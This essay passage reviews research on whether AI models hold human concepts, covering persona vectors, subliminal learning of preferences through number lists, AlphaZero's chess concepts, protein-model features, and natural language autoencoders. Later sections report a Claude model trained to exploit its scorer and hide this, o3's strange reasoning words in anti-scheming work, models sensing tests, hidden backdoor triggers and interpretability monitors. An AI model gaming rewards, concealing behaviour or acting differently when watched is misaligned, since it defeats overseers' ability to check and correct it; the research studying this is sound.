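Researchers use a similar method for the character that a model itself adopts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which are directions in the residual stream for traits such as a tendency to flatter. Given a plain-English description of a trait, an automated procedure gets the model to write responses with and without the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average internal states for the two groups. As with Schut and colleagues' topic vectors, researchers test it by adding it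 to the model's internal state while the model writes, which strengthens the trait. Subtracting it suppresses the trait. Vectors for different traits can be combined. One set has two vectors for each of the "Big Five" dimensions that psychologists use to describe personality, such as extraversion.

Nearly all the traits in these studies have ordinary names, and the interventions suggest that models use representations of these traits when they generate text. The studies therefore extend the weak claim from objects such as bridges and lemons to kinds of people. They can't support the strong claim, because researchers named each trait before they looked for it. A persona vector built from an English description can't reveal a kind of personality that English speakers have never described.

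### Which model wrote this?

Some regularities in text are much less familiar than signs of age or class. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected answers to the same prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier based on a language model to identify which model wrote each answer. It was correct for 97.1% of new texts, compared with 20% by chance. Using only the first token of each answer gave about 50% accuracy.

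To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers altered the texts. Shuffling the words lowered its accuracy only slightly, so a large part of the signal is how often each model uses particular words. But accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the texts, which changes most of the words, so the models must also differ in the content they choose. The classifier had more trouble separating closely related models. It scored 59.8% on four sizes of the same Qwen model, compared with 25% for guessing.

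The study doesn't show that people would fail at this task. Some of the clues are easy to describe, such as often opening with "Certainly!", heavy use of bullet points, or ChatGPT's tendency to give long explanations. But readers probably can't keep track of small differences in the frequency of thousands of words. Each difference would be easy to state, but the whole pattern has no name, and a complete description would look more like a table than a sentence.

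### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a stranger kind of signal, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. An instruction tells a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
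3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the instruction.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original experiments, which let no words about animals through, removed 23% to 38% of the answers. Each student trained on 10,000 of the rest.

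The effect can still be large. In Nief and colleagues' tests on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, wolves appeared in 8.9% of answers before training. Afterwards they appeared in up to 50.4% when the students trained and answered with the model's standard opening instruction, which identifies it as Qwen. This rose to 97.9% when the instruction named the model as ChatGPT in both stages. Vo and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer owls and passed the preference down a chain of students, each trained only on the previous one's numbers. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, but the first generation of students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%.

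The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students through an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The wolf preference was strongest with a medium-sized adapter and weak or absent with very small and very large ones. It also mostly vanished if the researchers trained students with the Qwen instruction but left it out when asking about animals. They found no effect when they trained all the model's weights, though others have since found one in a smaller model.

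### How a list of numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to find the trait in the numbers, and the models could not. This is some evidence against the possibility that the numbers have a meaning that people have missed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives the example of a cat-loving model that writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, a connection that an attentive reader might work out.

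Hadley and Gultepe tested the idea by adding random noise to the model's weights before making the teacher and the student from it. If the model learned the connection from human text, noise should blur it and weaken the effect. If the connection is an accident of the weights, noise should create more accidents for the teacher and student to share, strengthening the effect. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This is good evidence that accidental connections play a large part, though it doesn't rule out some meaningful ones.

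*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how an accidental side effect could transmit something as specific as a love of cats. On this account, the instruction to love cats acts much like adding one vector to the teacher's internal state. The vector makes "cat" a more likely favourite animal and also happens to make some numbers slightly more likely than others. Training pushes the student to copy the numbers. Since the student has the same weights as the teacher, adding the same vector is an effective way to do this, and the preference for cats comes with it.

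When Blank and colleagues removed the vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the change along the corresponding vector in trained students removed more than half of the preference. But Hadley and Gultepe found this pattern only when they had biased the teacher with a vector, not when they had used an instruction. The account therefore seems right for some cases, and its scope is still disputed.

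*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student often came to favour similar colours as well as the teacher's own. This does not prove that the numbers have a meaning related to colour. If the vectors for two shades of blue are similar, learning one would also promote the other, even if the link between blue and the numbers is accidental.

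### What happens when the two models differ

If the link is an accident of one model's weights, a different model shouldn't be able to use it. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo measured this more closely in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using small Pythia models that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

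| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The signal is therefore mostly, but not entirely, specific to one set of weights. Tang and colleagues also found a simple regularity in how often each number came first in a list. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only those frequencies, the new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family of models. Anyone could count how often each number appears, but people can't infer the animal from the count, because the connection between the two exists mainly in the weights of a particular model.

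The link between wolves and certain three-digit numbers in subliminal learning seems to be a by-product of fitting many things into one network. It is weak evidence that prediction requires concepts people lack, since making that link doesn't help a model predict human writing. Subliminal learning also doesn't reveal a concept that models share and people have overlooked, because the signal should then pass easily between models that had learned from the same text, and it doesn't.

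Signals in ordinary sentences behave differently. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studied pairs of better and worse answers that researchers chose because a biased model favoured them. Training on these pairs made several different models more sycophantic, and an automated search could find instructions that described the hidden trait.

### When behaviour and internal state disagree

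A student's answers don't show exactly what it has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most experiments use teachers that love the target animal. A student could answer "owl" because it has learned to love owls, or only because training has made the concept of an owl more active. A teacher that disliked owls could help separate these explanations.

A model can also have a trait that does not show in its answers. Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction and asked their tenth-generation students about animals again. None of the students mentioned owls, but on every question their internal states were still shifted toward those of the owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added one student's average shift to the original model, also without the instruction, that model began to mention owls.

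## Models trained without human language and models trained beyond it

If models get human concepts from language, a model trained without language should have few of them. Researchers can test this on models trained only on chess games or on protein and DNA sequences. They can also study language models after further training that rewards correct answers instead of predicting what a person wrote.

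The comparison with chess and biology models is limited because researchers usually look for concepts that people already have, as in most probing studies. They therefore learn only whether those concepts can develop without language. These models also aren't entirely free of human influence, since people invented chess and chose which proteins to study.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead. The network started from random weights and never trained on a human game.

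McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes on the network's 20 main layers at many points during its training. They trained some probes to predict quantities that the chess program Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate a position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and others to predict simpler facts, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

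All these concepts can be worked out from the position, so the information is always there in the network's input. To test whether the network puts it into a form that a simple probe can use, the researchers also trained probes on the raw input. Many concepts were easier to predict from the trained network than from the raw input. The probe for Stockfish's overall score reached an R² above 0.75 after ten layers. Another probe could tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. A second training run gave much the same results.

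Some of these concepts come with the game, since the input marks where the knights are and the rules define checkmate. Mobility and king safety aren't in the rules. Human players developed those concepts because they help to win, and AlphaZero trained to win the same game. Material became an important predictor of its network's evaluations early in training, and king safety and mobility did so only later.

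In all 12 of the largest errors where the probe for Stockfish's score favoured White more than the actual score did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further ahead during an exchange of pieces, so its evaluation formula can ignore a queen that is about to be captured, while AlphaZero's network has to take some account of it. The two programs seem to disagree here because they divide the work between search and evaluation differently, not because they have different standards for a good position.

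Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, looked for concepts in Leela Chess Zero, another program that learned through self-play, without choosing the concepts in advance. They trained dictionaries on the program, guessed what individual features meant, and tested each guess with a rule about the board. One feature was active only on squares that the player's knight could reach, though it missed 39% of them. The researchers list 21 features that they could interpret, out of many thousands. Researchers can therefore find familiar concepts without specifying them first, but the list doesn't show how common those concepts are.

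### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They paired the continuations that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal vectors z that separated the two at every step t:

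v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(worse, t)

The researchers used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones the program had learned late.

Many of the resulting directions were familiar or applied to a single position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they collected the network's internal vectors for positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and kept a concept only if the vectors from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

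The comparison with human games shows that a concept fits the positions AlphaZero reaches better than the positions people reach. It doesn't directly test what people know, since a player might have the concept but seldom get to use it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

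| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% before the lesson to 47% after it. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. But nobody took the second test without the lesson. Schut and colleagues accept that the grandmasters may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players at this level already do so. Teaching some players with puzzles from unrelated concepts would help to show whether the gain came from learning the specific concepts or from this general habit.

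In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, its natural square. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which invites Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White. Players already know about provoking pawns and sacrificing queens, so only the combination is new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

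The researchers can describe these concepts only roughly and warn that their explanations may be incomplete. The grandmasters received no descriptions. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, then people can learn at least some features from examples before anyone can put them into words.

### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report that human concepts fade inside a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained the transformer on positions from 10 million games that people played on Lichess. The chess engine Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and the transformer learned to predict which of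 128 ranges each estimate fell into.

This model was trained without prose, but it had more human influence than AlphaZero. People produced the positions, and Stockfish 16 had learned from the evaluations of an earlier version, which used human rules of thumb.

Lomasov and colleagues trained probes to detect six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre. The best probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers. By layer 15, near the output, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%; guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

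A fall in probe accuracy is weak evidence for that. The model may have used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that the probe can't read. Two of the three kinds of probe read only the token from which the model produces its estimate for one move. Once control of the centre has affected that estimate, the model may not need to keep a separate record of it there. The third kind read every token, yet it never scored above 67% on standard chess. The scores therefore depend heavily on the probe as well as on the model.

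Results from other chess models suggest more ordinary explanations. McGrath and colleagues found that probes for threats and for the balance of material also did best in AlphaZero's early layers and much worse later, and they interpret these concepts as intermediate steps. In Leela, some features in a late layer indicate the square a piece is about to leave, the square it is about to reach, and whether the position is nearly won or lost. Any chess player has these concepts, but a probe for control of the centre would not detect them.

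Human concepts don't always fade in a network's deeper layers, however. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the grandmaster study, drew on the same collection of strategic positions as Lomasov and colleagues. Its concept directions still separated positions with a concept from those without it 90% to 92% of the time near AlphaZero's output. The two studies measured accuracy differently, so the gap between their results may be smaller than it looks. Researchers would have to find out what the transformer's deeper layers contain in place of human concepts to show that those layers are alien.

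Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, using 240 newly labelled positions. They report that accuracy fell by 10% to 20% and infer that the model relies on memorised patterns. But their table shows drops of 1 to 12 percentage points for probes trained on standard chess. Those probes were not trained on any Chess960 positions, so some of the drop may come from the probes rather than the model.

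### Features of protein and DNA models

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2, a model that learns to predict missing amino acids. They compared the features the autoencoders found with 433 categories from Swiss-Prot, a database that describes the parts of known proteins and their functions, such as where a protein binds another molecule.

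Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a category, and the matches covered up to 143 categories. The researchers also shuffled the model's weights, the same control that Bricken and colleagues used. In the shuffled model, no feature matched a biological category, though hundreds still matched a single type of amino acid.

A match is a looser relation than it sounds. Simon and Zou required an F1 score above 0.5, where

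F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One feature is active at only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase, an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. It had perfect precision on the 45 examples in the test, but the enzyme's characteristic region is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall was only 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. The researchers instead counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. This is a sensible way to find features related to a category, but a feature active at two positions doesn't mark the same region that biologists do.

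Swiss-Prot categories accounted for fewer than 20% of the features. Larger models match more categories. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found matches for 233 of 476 categories in the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, and for 72 to 95 in the small version, depending on the type of autoencoder. Some features without a match may still be familiar to biologists. Simon and Zou found a group of features that responded to one family of enzymes, although no Swiss-Prot category in their test covered that family.

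Language models can write descriptions for the rest. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features in a dictionary for a newer protein model. Describing every feature doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are correct. For example, the developers of the DNA model Evo 2 linked one of its features to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's. In *LAMBDA*, a test of prophage detection, the feature marked prophages cleanly in some new genomes but gave noisy or unrelated signals in others.

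Biologists' categories are human concepts, but experiments on molecules shaped them. When a model recovers binding sites from sequences alone, that is good evidence that some human concepts match divisions that exist in the world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

### Concepts through the stages of Tulu 3

Training after text prediction could move a language model's concepts away from people's or towards them. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the concepts move in Tulu 3, a model whose developers released every stage. Tulu 3 starts as Llama 3.1 8B and learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, then to favour the better of two answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems.

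The researchers ran each version on the same Wikipedia sentences and grouped tokens whose internal vectors lay close together. They treated each group as a concept and let tokens belong to groups to different degrees. To compare two versions, they measured how similar the group memberships of every pair of tokens were within each version. If the similarity for "Monday" and "Friday" is 0.9 in one version and 0.7 in the other, the difference for that pair is 0.2. The alignment score is 1 minus the average difference over all pairs.

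Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest shift. Alignment with the original model dropped sharply at layer 15 and stayed lower until about layer 22. The versions before and after reinforcement learning were the most alike, with scores of about 0.85 in most layers. Reinforcement learning also mostly preserved the concepts in late layers. Since all the scores were above 0.8, Specht and colleagues suggest that most concepts form during text prediction and that later training changes them only moderately.

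The scores are hard to interpret on their own, because even unrelated groupings will keep many of the same pairs of tokens apart. In later layers, only about 40% of tokens belonged to any group. Wikipedia sentences would also rarely activate concepts that matter mainly in conversation or problem solving, such as what a user is asking for, so the study could miss the concepts most likely to change.

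The effect of reinforcement learning may also be small because Tulu 3 received so little of it, and it may not be small in models trained with far more. The alignment score does not show whether a change makes a model more humanlike or less. Studdiford and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions fit human similarity judgements better, so the shift during supervised fine-tuning could well have made the model more humanlike.

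### Does reinforcement learning change the language of reasoning?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the training reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning doesn't have to stay in ordinary English. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that the reasoning of R1-Zero, a model trained largely this way, mixed languages and was often hard to read. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the language of the reasoning more consistent but slightly lowered the model's performance.

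The lower performance may mean that mixing languages helped a little, or only that a second goal competed with the first. Either way, a mixture of Chinese and English is still human language, and there is no sign that R1-Zero moved away from human concepts when it stopped using ordinary English.

OpenAI's model o3 sometimes reasons in stranger language. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, quotes passages where words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" recur in ways that ordinary English doesn't explain. The words might be shorthand with a stable meaning, or a habit that the reward didn't penalize. If they are shorthand, replacing them should change the model's answers, and each should play the same role in different problems. Even then, the shorthand could stand for familiar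 ideas, so it wouldn't show that the model had developed new concepts.

### Language, the world and human limits

Models trained on chess and proteins suggest that shared concepts come from the world rather than from human language, at least where people's concepts also had to work in practice. A model can represent king safety or a binding site without any human language. These results are much weaker evidence about concepts such as freedom of speech, because chess games and proteins contain nothing of the kind.

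Tulu 3 offers some evidence that language shapes a model's concepts, since the concepts it formed while predicting text largely survived training with other goals. Specht and colleagues also looked for concepts active in both an English sentence and its Mandarin translation. Translated pairs shared more concepts than mismatched pairs, by the widest margin in Qwen models, a smaller one in Llama and almost none in GPT-2. They present this as evidence against the Platonic representation hypothesis. But GPT-2 trained mainly on English and can hardly read Mandarin, so its result can't show whether the two languages lead to the same concepts.

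The differences between AlphaZero and the grandmasters suggest that human limits are another source of human concepts. People get tired, run short of time and play opponents who make mistakes. The 2023 version of the grandmaster study suggests that they therefore simplify winning positions, complicate drawn ones and choose "safe" moves that leave little room for error. AlphaZero played only against itself, and its training did not reward quick wins. It gave less weight to material and more to space and active pieces.

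The concept of a safe move in this sense is useful to a player who might blunder. AlphaZero had little need for it, but a language model needs it to predict what people write about chess. Whether a model learns concepts like this one may depend on whether it trains on human text, because that text reflects its writers' limits as well as the world they wrote about.

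## Attempts to put a model's internal states into words

If a language model's concepts are human ones, researchers should be able to translate its internal states into ordinary language without losing much. Some have tested this by teaching a model a new word and asking it what the word means. Others have trained models to describe internal vectors in plain text.

### The argument from insufficient vocabulary

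Hewitt and colleagues doubt that existing words are enough to describe a model's concepts. They compare these concepts to the Dutch "gezelligheid", a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, which has no single equivalent in English. They also think new words guard against mistaking a model's concepts for human ones. Researchers who call a neuron that predicts favourable reviews a "sentiment neuron" may forget that what it responds to probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

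They also don't expect larger models to close the gap. Changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically change a model's answer, and a model that outperforms people may have concepts that people lack. They suggest such a concept lay behind a surprising move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

The argument can't be evidence that people and machines understand the world differently, because that is one of its premises. "Gezelligheid" is a human concept too, and English speakers can learn it from a description and a few examples. How well a concept translates depends on how much is lost when a description replaces the word.

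### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, measured this loss in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example contained a question, a request for the kind of answer the new word names, and an answer with a particular property, such as being a single sentence. They then asked Gemma for synonyms or a description of the word. Finally, they replaced the word with Gemma's reply and checked whether the reply had the same effect, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

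Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. The researchers took this for a mistake until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions and the average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by "Repeat." The word also shortened the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" may describe the new word better than the researchers' label.

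For longer descriptions, Gemma answered a questionnaire about each word, and a stronger model condensed the replies into one instruction. The table shows what share of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each version closed.

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
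| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, which counts against the claim that existing vocabulary is insufficient. But the researchers had chosen properties with ordinary names, so good descriptions already existed. The worst failure doesn't show a shortage of words either, since "use the word 'like' a lot" describes the property. The researchers suspect that even the 32% came partly from the stronger model noticing how often Gemma used "like" in its replies.

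A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The one for wrong answers specified misspellings, random characters and single words from a list. The training answers scored an average of 7.6 out of 10 for wrongness, while closing 127% of the gap implies a score of about 9.3. The description therefore seems to have produced cruder answers than those Gemma had learned from.

Some of the odd synonyms may come from the new words' starting vectors, each a copy of the vector for "accurate" or "single". Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word, which started as "accurate", included "exact" and "precise". Its synonyms for the word about using "like", which started as "single", included "solitary" and "lone". The starting vectors don't explain "lack", but trying random words in the same request would show how much of the shortening is specific to "lack".

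Another, much less familiar property was that Gemini assigned an answer a higher probability than a reference answer. When the prompt used a new word for this property, 67% of Gemma's answers had it, compared with 28% when the prompt contained examples instead. A person can state the property in a sentence but would struggle to write an answer that has it.

### Training a model to describe vectors

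In 2025, researchers used examples with known answers to train systems to describe internal states. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained a model to explain features from sparse autoencoders. The target for each feature was the description that best helped another model predict where the feature would be active. Karvonen and colleagues trained "activation oracles", which answer questions about an activation vector, such as what language the text that produced it is in.

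Some studies have found that a model explains its own internal states better than another model does. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this to architecture, because a model already works with the kind of vectors it is explaining, while another model first has to learn how those vectors correspond to its own. This explanation seems safer than introspection, especially since Claude 3.5 Haiku described its own method of addition incorrectly.

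*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs no known answers for training. A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an internal vector in place of a token and produces a few short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only those passages and produces an estimate of the vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the estimate is close to the original, and the reconstructor is trained to reduce its error.

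The score is the share of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a natural language autoencoder also works on lightly retrained versions of its model, with little loss in score. Word analogies gave some evidence that the translation combines parts of meaning rather than just attaching a separate label to each vector.

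### What the translations have revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The translation of the model's internal state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the translation, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. When they added the difference to the model's internal state, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is good evidence that the translation contained something the model used.

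Translations of internal states have also led researchers to facts they could check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. The translations repeatedly described the user as a native speaker of the other language well before the model switched to it. The researchers suspected that the training data was faulty, and found examples in it that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

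In another test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Agents with access to the translations could identify the cause without seeing the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. They are increasingly needed because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A translation can help investigators find a problem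 even if it leaves out much of the internal state, so the tools' success is limited evidence that the model's concepts are human.

### Where the fluent English comes from

The reconstruction score does not reward readable or truthful English. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, then trained both parts on its summaries. A penalty during later training kept the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries. In some early runs without the summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score still rose.

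The starting point of training may also affect the content of the descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* examined autoencoders that initially gave implausible descriptions, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. Training raised the plausibility of their descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In autoencoders that started with more plausible descriptions, plausibility fell during training from 21% to 7.6%. According to the post, these results cast doubt on the method's usefulness if they also hold at larger scale.

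Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report better results for the Claude models, where the translations became more informative with training. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same as reconstruction improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's output included the name of a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens.

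A verbalizer's description can also allow a state to be reconstructed accurately while misdescribing the state's role. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description needs only enough information to identify a vector. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without explaining what is in it.

Their main example concerns safety tests. Translations for Opus 4.6 often indicated that the model thought it was being tested, even when its written answers did not mention this. These translations became less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic, and more common when they pushed the model's internal state towards awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format could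 change in the same way. The verbalizer may have used a familiar human idea, "the model believes it is being tested", to describe something narrower.

Filtering can also make a model's states look more human. Anthropic's recent J++ lens reads middle layers as single tokens and removes tokens that seem spurious. It shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. But a filter that removes tokens because they make no sense to people will also hide states that no token describes well.

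### Measurements that could expose a bad translation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried several checks that go beyond the basic score.

| Check | What it could expose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the description, reorder it or translate it into French | A private code in the wording | Small falls in the score |
| Compress it to two or three sentences | Dependence on many details | A substantial fall |
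| Delete one claim at a time | Claims that contribute nothing | Deleting true claims did more harm on average, but the results were noisy |
| Edit the description and steer the model with the change | A description unrelated to behaviour | The rhyme changed about half the time |

The first result is good evidence that the Claude autoencoders rely mostly on what their descriptions mean. This check matters because a medium people can read may still carry information they can't see. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026), for example, translated internal vectors into small pictures and back, then let the model continue from the reconstructed vectors. Tiny changes to the pixels could greatly alter the model's predictions while the picture still looked much the same.

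The missing 20% to 40% of the variance may include states with no human equivalent, but it may also include ordinary details that didn't fit into the description, or mistakes by the reconstructor. A small part of a vector can also matter a great deal. Haiku, for example, uses a character count held in a few dimensions to predict line breaks. Researchers could put the reconstructed vector back into the model and see which predictions get worse. If line-break predictions worsened most, the translation would have lost the count, even if its overall score was high.

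Researchers could also test the verbalizer on states whose role they already know. A count that restarts at "@@" would be a good case, because the obvious description, "position in the line", is wrong. If the verbalizer produced that description anyway, the reconstructor might still recover the right vector, having learned which vectors the verbalizer usually describes that way. But people who predicted the model's behaviour from the description alone would get the line breaks wrong. Dense features that nobody has described would be a harder test, since there is no correct answer to compare with.

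An accurate description doesn't show that people share the concept, because they can also describe unfamiliar ones, such as Haiku's feature for being 20 to 45 characters into an almost full line. To help tell these apart, researchers could limit the verbalizer to one word, then a sentence, then a page, and record the score at each length for each kind of state. A familiar concept should need only a few words, and one that people can describe but have no name for should need more. If the score stayed low at every length, the state might represent something that people have no concept of.

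An internal state that a method fails to put into words would be only a candidate for a non-human concept, because the fault might lie in the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put the trigger into words, even when other methods can detect it. The trigger could be an ordinary phrase that people would easily understand.
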